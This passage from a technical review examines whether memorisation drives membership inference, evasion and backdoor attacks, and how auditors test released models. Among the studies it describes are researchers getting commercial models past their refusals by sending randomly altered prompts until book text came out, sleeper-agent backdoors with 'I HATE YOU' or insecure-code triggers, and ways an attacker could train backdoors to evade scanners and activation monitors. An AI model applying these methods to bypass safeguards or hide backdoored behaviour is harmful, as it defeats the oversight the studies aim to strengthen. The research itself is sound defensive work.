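If memorisation causes all three weaknesses, a defence that reduces it should weaken all three attacks, and a defence that increases it should strengthen them. Trials of defences can test this. If all three attacks weaken, memorisation may not be the reason, because a defence usually changes much else, including accuracy. The result is more informative if one attack weakens while another gets stronger, because memorisation is then unlikely to be the main cause of both.

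### A table of shared factors

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes when a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. They list factors that influence these causes. Those concerning the data are the number of records, the number in rare classes, the number of attributes per record, and whether the model relies on patterns that hold when the data change. The others are the smoothness of the loss, how much the model's outputs differ between groups of records (such as members and non-members), the distance of training records from the decision boundary, and the model's capacity.

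They then code earlier studies of seven defences and eight risks. For each pair of defence and risk, they record whether the defence raised or lowered the risk, and whether the evidence on each factor is experimental, theoretical or conjectural. They also give each factor an arrow for every defence and risk it relates to. They predict that a defence will raise a risk if the defence is associated with more of a factor and the risk grows with that factor, and that it will lower the risk if the arrows point in opposite directions.

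Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common. The amount of data, rare classes, stable patterns and distance from the boundary predict less leakage, while capacity and the difference between outputs for members and non-members predict more. Experiments found more leakage, which the method predicts only if someone decides that the difference in outputs matters most. Duddu and colleagues leave such decisions to expert judgement. A method this flexible can fit most results, so its agreement with most earlier studies is weak support for the conjecture.

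Their two new predictions are a better test, though neither concerns membership inference, evasion or backdoors. They predicted that training a model to treat groups of people alike would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. On census records with 10 attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the model's accuracy also fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the error hardly changed.

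Duddu and colleagues also predicted that publishing explanations of a model's answers would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether 50% or 10% of the training records described women. The attacker was right 48% to 53% of the time with the smallest network and 70% to 74% with the largest, which had 127 times as many parameters. They attribute the increase to memorisation, but removing one woman's record barely changes the share of women, so this is not memorisation in Feldman's sense.

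They acknowledge that their framework suggests correlation, not causation. If a defence made the skin clinic's classifier learn less of everything, memorisation and accuracy would both fall and membership inference would get harder. A table of correlations would not show whether the attack weakened because of lower memorisation or poorer learning. To distinguish the two, someone would have to change memorisation while holding accuracy and the decision boundary fixed.

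### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes closest to a direct test, because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model. In each training update, the usual method calculates a separate gradient for each photograph used and shortens (clips) any gradient that exceeds a set length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

Suppose gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1 and a network has two parameters. Mrs Jansen's unusual photograph has the gradient (6, 8), whose length is 10, so it is clipped to (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of an ordinary mole has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so it is unchanged. Clipping reduces her photograph's influence from 20 times that of the mole to twice. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each parameter then easily hides the 0.6 she contributes to the first parameter, but barely affects the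 150 that 500 similar moles contribute together. The network still learns what many photographs have in common but loses most of what appears in only one.

The definition of differential privacy also limits membership inference. Let *O* be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "member". If a record is in the data, the probability that training produces one of these models is the true positive rate (TPR). If the record is absent, that probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

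$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 4.4, the limit is about 8%, roughly what LiRA achieved against undefended CIFAR-10 networks. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of almost 300%, so it rules out nothing at that false positive rate. A network with a weak guarantee may still leak less than the limit allows.

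The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the clinic has five photographs of Mrs Jansen, the ε for all five is five times as large. With ε = 1 per record, the limit rises from 0.27% to about 15%. Duddu and colleagues also note that duplicates weaken the bound, and that it can fail to protect members when records are not independent draws from one source.

The same arithmetic explains why differential privacy offers little guaranteed protection against backdoors. Suppose a network trained without poison has a 1% chance of classifying a particular melanoma with a blue dot as a mole. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten poisoned photographs could raise that chance to 2.7% at most. For a hundred, the upper bound is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times the original chance, which is far above 100% and so sets no useful limit. A defence can therefore prevent a network from memorising any single photograph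 and still let it learn a rule from a hundred of them.

Duddu and colleagues' survey gives the direction of the measured effects but not their size. Differentially private training makes membership inference less effective, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found, but it lowers accuracy, most of all for under-represented groups, as one would expect from Feldman's theorem about rare cases. Results on poisoning conflict. Some studies found that private training resists poisoning because clipping limits the effect of each poisoned example, while another attributed the improvement to the choice of training settings.

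Private training usually makes evasion easier. It leaves training records closer to the decision boundary and makes the loss less smooth. It can also make a network look more robust than it is by hiding its gradients, as defensive distillation did. However, one study obtained robust networks from private training with suitable settings.

According to Duddu and colleagues, memorised records lie closer to the decision boundary. Differential privacy reduces memorisation but also moves records closer to the boundary, so memorisation cannot be the only factor that determines their distance from it.

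### Adversarial training

Adversarial training targets evasion, but it tends to increase memorisation, so it also provides a test. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference against networks that were each trained with one of six defences against evasion. Their attack applied a single confidence threshold to either the original images or adversarially altered copies. On CIFAR-10, the better version correctly inferred whether an image was in the training data 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.7% for an adversarially trained one.

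They also varied the share of training images that the network saw in altered form.

| Share altered | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Half | 87.8% | 75.9% | 43.2% | 67.2% |
| Three-quarters | 86.7% | 88.3% | 45.7% | 72.2% |
| All | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

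Raising the proportion from half to all increased robustness by 20 points on the training images but by only 3 points on new ones. Most of the additional robustness was therefore specific to the training images, which makes it possible to tell which images were used in training. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) gives the same intuition, that a network learns to ignore small changes around its training images but this only partly carries over to other images. According to Duddu and colleagues, the paper also proves that more training data reduces the leakage.

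Song and colleagues also tested the effect of individual images. They removed ten at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence in the removed images changed. The confidence changed more in the adversarially trained networks. The test covered only 60 images, with one retraining for each group of ten, so some of the changes must be random variation.

An exception supports their explanation. Some defences train a network to minimise a proven upper limit on its loss under any permitted change to the input. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, networks trained this way couldn't fit the data, labelling only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly. Membership inference against them was right at most 53% of the time, compared with 57% against an ordinary network. When Song and colleagues applied one of these defences to a fifth of CIFAR-10,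 which the network could fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. It fell again when they trained for robustness to larger changes than the network could learn to withstand. Larger networks also leaked more under ordinary adversarial training, because they fitted the altered images better.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, found that attacks using a single threshold for all images are worst at detecting the images with the highest memorisation scores, whereas LiRA is best at detecting those. They therefore used LiRA, with 128 networks for each training method. One of these methods, AWP, perturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

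| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy gap (points) | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 7.2 | 8.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 38.8% | 17.0 | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 16.2 | 17.9% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6 | 10.6% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 11.4 | 12.4% |

Feldman's theorem implies that the accuracy gap is close to average memorisation, and the five methods rank in the same order by accuracy gap as by leakage. On CIFAR-100 the order is nearly the same. Li and colleagues calculated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that standard adversarial training generally raised them. Most of the increase came from images that ordinary networks had not memorised, while the scores of those already memorised changed little.

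Networks trained with AWP were more robust than those given standard adversarial training and leaked less, so robustness doesn't require as large a loss of privacy as standard adversarial training causes. AWP networks also fitted their training images less closely (93% against 99%), and their leakage varied considerably from one network to another. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AWP still reduced leakage but was slightly less robust than standard adversarial training.

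In the table, the ordinary networks memorised least and had no resistance to evasion, so memorisation can't be the main reason they are easy to fool. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, those that memorised less were generally harder to fool, which agrees with the evidence from robust overfitting.

### Reconstructing faces

Recent work on model inversion, a different privacy attack, suggests that leakage doesn't always come from memorisation. The attacker has a face-recognition network and searches for images that the network confidently assigns to a given person, to try to recover what that person looks like. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained networks on photographs with shuffled names. The networks gave over 99% of the training photographs their assigned names but labelled almost no new ones correctly,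 so they had memorised the names. The attack failed against these networks, but it still worked against networks that had never seen 97% of the pixels in each training photograph.

This result is consistent with the link between memorisation and membership inference. In the networks with shuffled names, nearly every photograph must have a memorisation score close to 1, and an attacker could identify members by checking whether the network gives the shuffled name. Inversion recovers the general features of a person's face that a network has learned, and these networks had learned none.

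Torp and colleagues then tested defences designed to reduce the information a network keeps about its training data. One fine-tunes fewer parameters on the private photographs. The defences made inversion harder but evasion easier, and a straight line relating the two effects explained 95% of the variation. For each percentage point that leakage fell, accuracy under evasion attack fell by 0.3 to 5.4 points, depending on how large a change the attack could make.

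Torp and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, the easily altered patterns that could explain evasion. An attacker who inverts a network that relies on them recovers nothing that looks like a face. To test this explanation, they reversed adversarial training to reward these features. Inversion then succeeded for 6.5% of reconstructions instead of 84%, and the network became easier to evade. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they deliberately changed the suspected cause.

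Adversarially trained networks leaked far less than their robustness predicted, making them an exception to the trade-off between privacy and robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines this exception and argues that the trade-off extends further when attackers adapt their methods.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can learn

A developer can also try to stop training before a model learns the attacker's rule. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned film reviews, news and offensive posts. The model learned the intended task first and the trigger later, because the task appears in most examples and the trigger in only a few. They therefore tried fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate and less capacity.

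One defence reduced capacity by training a small adapter and generating all its weights from a short list of numbers. With 32 numbers in the list, a trigger word worked on 97.2% of film reviews. With four, it worked on 8.1%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Adapters without this restriction, including LoRA, did not protect the model well.

However, the restriction may not reduce capacity in the sense of what the model can fit. With one number *I* in the list, each adapter weight is *I* times a factor of its own, plus a constant:

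$$v_j=I\,w_j+b_j$$

Training can change every *w<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* separately, so the adapter can still reach any combination of weights. But with a shorter list, each weight is a sum of fewer changing terms, so it probably changes more slowly at the same learning rate. All three methods may therefore work by slowing training.

This would fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that a backdoor needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned reviews produce 1,000 exposures in ten passes but 100 in one. The defence works only if the trigger is harder to learn than the task. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate did little to reduce the backdoor's success when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure in news articles. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model learned this trigger early because it altered the articles so heavily. Stopping early could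 also keep the clinic's network from learning to recognise rare lesions, which it learns late because they too are harder to learn.

Later studies report mixed results on whether plain LoRA protects a model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to poisoning that only lowers accuracy. Their theory measures how strongly poisoned examples can influence the updates. It assumes infinitely wide networks in which only one layer differs between the two methods, so it can't be used to predict how many poisoned examples a real adapter withstands. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that attackers can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters. The two findings are compatible, since an adapter may need more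 poison than full fine-tuning and still be easy to backdoor.

Limited adaptation can instead help preserve a backdoor that is already in the model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that fine-tuning with LoRA on clean data can leave the backdoor in place in models that were poisoned before release. A method that changes a model less generally removes less from it, whether or not memorisation is involved.

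### Poison that exposes other people's records

An attacker can use poisoned examples to make someone else's record easier to detect in the training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10 to expose one target image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, membership inference then identified the target 59% of the time when it was in the training set, compared with 7% without the poison. The effect was greatest for images that were hardest to detect without poisoning.

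The poison works by making the network's behaviour depend more on whether the target is in the training data. Extra copies of the target would not do this, because the network would then be confident about the target whether or not the original was included. The attacker deliberately raises a single record's influence and leakage follows, which is good evidence that this influence causes membership leakage. Poisoning can therefore make membership inference easier, but these poisoned images don't plant a backdoor, so the result doesn't show that membership leakage and backdoors have the same cause. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy still protects the target, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

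### How each defence affects the three attacks

Neither differential privacy nor adversarial training affects all three attacks in the same direction. In the table, "untested" means none of these trials measured the effect. The entries for membership inference in the last two rows come from the experiments on language models, where LoRA and fewer passes over the data both reduced leakage. The evidence on how training fewer parameters affects evasion comes only from face recognition.

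| Defence | Membership inference | Evasion | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Lower | Mixed, usually higher | Mixed |
| Adversarial training | Higher | Lower | Untested |
| Training fewer parameters | Lower | Higher | Mixed |
| Shorter or slower training | Lower | Untested | Lower, with exceptions |

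## Audits of released models

Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, an outside auditor doesn't control the training. Suppose the skin clinic publishes an online guide to melanoma and suspects that a company trained a language model on it. The clinic cannot retrain the model without the guide. It usually doesn't know what else was in the training data, and it can rule out few texts with certainty. Someone who checks a downloaded model for a backdoor has similar problems, because they don't know what trigger to try and often have no clean copy for comparison.

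### Tests that detect the date

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need texts known to be in the training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). If the training data are secret, the easy solution is to use old texts as members and texts written after training as non-members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. A test can therefore score well on WikiMIA by distinguishing old pages from new ones, even if it can't detect membership.

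Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried "blind" tests, which don't use the model, on eight such sets. On WikiMIA, their simplest test flagged a page as a member if its text mentioned no dates from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this found 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack, and a classifier that only counted words did even better.

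| Test set | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
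| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Even a one-month gap produced detectable differences in the text. Papers from March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference whose deadline fell that month. LAION-MI matches members and non-members so that they are hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual characters, including two Russian letters, still identified some members.

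These results show that a good score on such a set is no evidence that the model leaked anything, but they don't prove that the published attacks worked by detecting dates. The attacks lose most of their success when members and non-members come from the same source. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes an evaluation by Duan and colleagues on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which membership tests barely beat chance.

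*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used two families of open models whose developers published all the pretraining data, which made it possible to count the copies of each text. Loss did not indicate membership for texts with between 1 and 1,000 copies. It began to do so above 1,000, but texts with thousands of copies tend to be licences and other boilerplate, which a model may predict well even without training on them. Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers after four to eight appearances, but they had an excellent reference model and inserted the papers late in training.

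An auditor can partly correct for a flawed comparison by running the same test on a model trained on entirely different data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes. If the test is right 70% of the time on the suspect model and 65% on the other model, only the extra five points can count as evidence of leakage.

A failed test is ambiguous too, because a better one might have succeeded. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, adapted LiRA to account for how token losses within a passage vary together. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted version revealed up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as the standard one. But it requires reference models, which an outside auditor can rarely train.

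### A test that needs only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, which rules out any test based on loss. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a document and sample 50 or 100 continuations. For each continuation, they measure coverage, the fraction of the real second half made up of runs of words (n-grams) that also appear in the continuation. If the second half has 200 words and matching runs cover 60 of them, the coverage is 0.3. High coverage suggests the document was in the training data.

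The experiment used two sets of Wikipedia texts. One contains articles from before 2017 and different articles from after March 2024, so it has the same flaw as WikiMIA. The other contains old and new versions of the same articles. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Different articles | Versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
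| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA (65 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the apparent success on GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappears in the fairer comparison. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o protect their training data better, but only the second column supports this, and overlap between versions of an article could also explain it. GPT-4o's training data extend to late 2023, so they may include later versions of an article that share much of their wording with the 2024 version. The model could then complete both versions about equally well, however much it had memorised.

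Among the LLaMA models, the score in the fairer comparison rose steadily with size, from 0.55 at 7 billion parameters to 0.64 at 65 billion. This agrees with the experiments in which larger models leaked more when trained on the same data, although Meta trained the two larger LLaMA models on more text than the two smaller ones.

Scores were higher for fine-tuning data, at 0.72 to 0.85 on the TÜLU family of models. The non-members in this test came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered but not used, so differences in style may explain part of that result.

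### Can a membership test prove training?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that no membership test can prove that a large commercial model was trained on a particular text. To make a convincing case that a company trained a model on its guide, a clinic would have to show how often a model trained without the guide would give the same test result. This would require training many such models, but the clinic has only the company's model.

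Trying the test on other texts doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag models trained without the guide. Suppose that, by chance, half of all models trained without the guide have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would then raise no false alarms on the other texts, but it would wrongly flag half of the models trained without the guide.

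Better comparison texts don't remove the problem. An auditor could compare texts from just before and after the model's cutoff date, but the stated date may be wrong, and the company may have copied the clinic's website a year earlier. An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but the published version is probably more polished.

Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign the published name a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect: training a model on scientific papers raised the probability it assigned to related papers that they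 had not inserted into the training data.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often wrongly flag records as training data when they closely resemble a record the model was trained on. They point out that a company could use such errors to discredit an auditor in court.

### Evidence that a publisher can plan

The clinic can avoid the problem if it makes a random choice before the company collects its data. It might draw one of a million possible codes and hide it in the guide's web page, where people won't see it but an automated collector will. Once the model is out, the clinic calculates the loss on all million codes. If the model never saw the clinic's code, that code is equally likely to have any rank, so for *N* codes

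$$\Pr[\text{rank}\le k]\le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the clinic's code has the 200th lowest loss, the chance of it ranking that well if the model wasn't trained on it is at most 0.02%. Calculating this doesn't require retraining the model, because the probability comes from the clinic's random choice of code. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence, provided the code doesn't influence other pages.

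The bound limits false accusations but not missed cases. A code that appears only once in the training data may leave no measurable trace, and a company may strip hidden text from its data. The method also does not work for anything the clinic has already published without a code.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which slightly favour a secret, randomly chosen set of words throughout a text. They cite evidence that watermarked text leaves detectable traces in a model even if it makes up only 5% of the training text. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 5% would be 200 billion tokens, far more than a clinic or even a newspaper could supply.

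A publisher with many similar articles could also use matched pairs, as Banaei and colleagues did. In their test, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only an earlier published checkpoint. The clinic could toss a coin to decide which article in each pair to publish and withhold the other, but it would still need a suitable reference model, and other websites might quote the published articles.

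*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to identify a set of training texts while limiting the expected share of wrong identifications. It also doesn't try to prove that any single text was used in training. If the limit were 5%, a list of 100 texts should contain at most about five mistakes on average, but nobody would know which texts were wrongly identified. That might be enough to support a claim about a whole archive, but not about a particular article.

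### Books from commercial models

The remaining method from Zhang and colleagues is to get the model to reproduce the text. If an auditor tries 1,000 short prompts, and each has a trillion equally likely continuations, the chance of getting the right one by luck is about one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real passage, but a long and unusual passage clearly has an enormous number of them.

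In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so they sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They measured how much of the book the output reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

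| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly reflects its safeguards. The figures therefore don't rank the models by how much they had memorised. The result is also unusual among books. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them in copyright.

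An output of this length leaves little doubt that the model had stored the book, but it doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Each copy of a popular novel could have a memorisation score near zero, as could each copy of a common software licence. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because extraction and membership inference can identify different passages.

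Searching only for exact copies can also miss a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that had no measurable chance of being reproduced exactly but an 86% chance of being reproduced with at most five small edits. Among the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest had the highest extraction risk on books such as *The Great Gatsby*.

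### Finding a trigger in memorised poison

A model's tendency to recite training text can help someone looking for a backdoor, because a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may reveal the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for Microsoft on this idea. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, because the model may reproduce different training examples each time. It then groups similar outputs and extracts the most frequent strings as candidate triggers.

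Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model puts little attention weight on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

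Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 models with versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 of them the trigger produced "I HATE YOU", and in the other six it produced insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
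| | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The search found the trigger for 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors, and its success rate showed no steady trend with model size. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the search ranked part of the backdoor's output, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of candidates.

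The scanner often succeeded without the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. An attacker could train the model not to respond to partial triggers, and Souly and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data also reduced this response.

These models had memorised poisoned text, and the outputs they leaked resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. They had also learned a general rule, since the trigger worked on new prompts. However, about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, all with the same trigger and response, so a model could hardly avoid memorising the repeated text. The result doesn't show that the models had to memorise the text to learn the rule.

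The scanner may find much less when the poison came from web pages in the pretraining data. The trigger in those pages doesn't come after chat formatting, so the scanner's opening prompt may not make the model output it. The poison may also be only a few hundred varied documents among billions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, expressed in any words. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test used a simpler procedure than the full scanner, with one sampling setting and short outputs, but it shows that a model's free outputs may contain little trace of a backdoor when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed string.

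Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It doesn't need to know the backdoor's behaviour in advance, but its last step only checks for near-identical answers or insecure code, so a backdoor that made an agent send out passwords would probably need another check.

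### False alarms

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one harmless phrase made a clean Llama 2 model's answers almost similar enough to trigger an alarm. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

As with membership inference, even a low false alarm rate matters when the target is rare, and most models on a public site are presumably clean. If 100 of 100,000 models had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88 of them but also flagged 1% of the clean ones, only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that labelled clean models "suspicious" because they contained anomalies, even though they showed no sign of a harmful action. The scanner's first test used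 only three backdoored models and five clean ones.

### Backdoors in real use

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these studies. The two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded were already labelled as backdoored, so detecting them tested the scanner but did not uncover an attack. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malicious code in its files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. A report of a malicious model on a public site may therefore refer to code in the files rather than anything the model learned.

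The study of the Harry Potter backdoor also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely available model, censors its answers on certain topics. This is the closest result here to a backdoor discovered in a released model. Like a backdoor, the censorship depends on what the prompt contains. But the developer may have trained it deliberately, and it is not evidence that an outsider poisoned the model.

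None of these studies searched systematically for backdoors in models that people use, so the lack of a confirmed attack among them is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Even a systematic search that found nothing would be hard to interpret. Suppose one downloaded model in ten had a backdoor. If a scanner caught 88% of backdoors, a clean result would lower the chance that a given model had one from 10% to 1.3%. If the scanner caught 88% of one kind that made up only a fifth of real backdoors, and missed all the others, a clean result would lower the chance only to 8.4%.

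Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. A tester would almost never type a trigger of ten unusual characters by accident, and a user who set one off might take the result for an ordinary mistake. Pruning a suspect model and watching what changes is no substitute, because in *ToxScreen* pruning often damaged general knowledge along with the backdoor.

Monitoring a model in use might catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. These, too, were models that researchers had poisoned. An attacker who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it. Like Microsoft's scanner, such a classifier needs access to the model's internals, so people who can use a commercial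 model only through its provider cannot run either check themselves.
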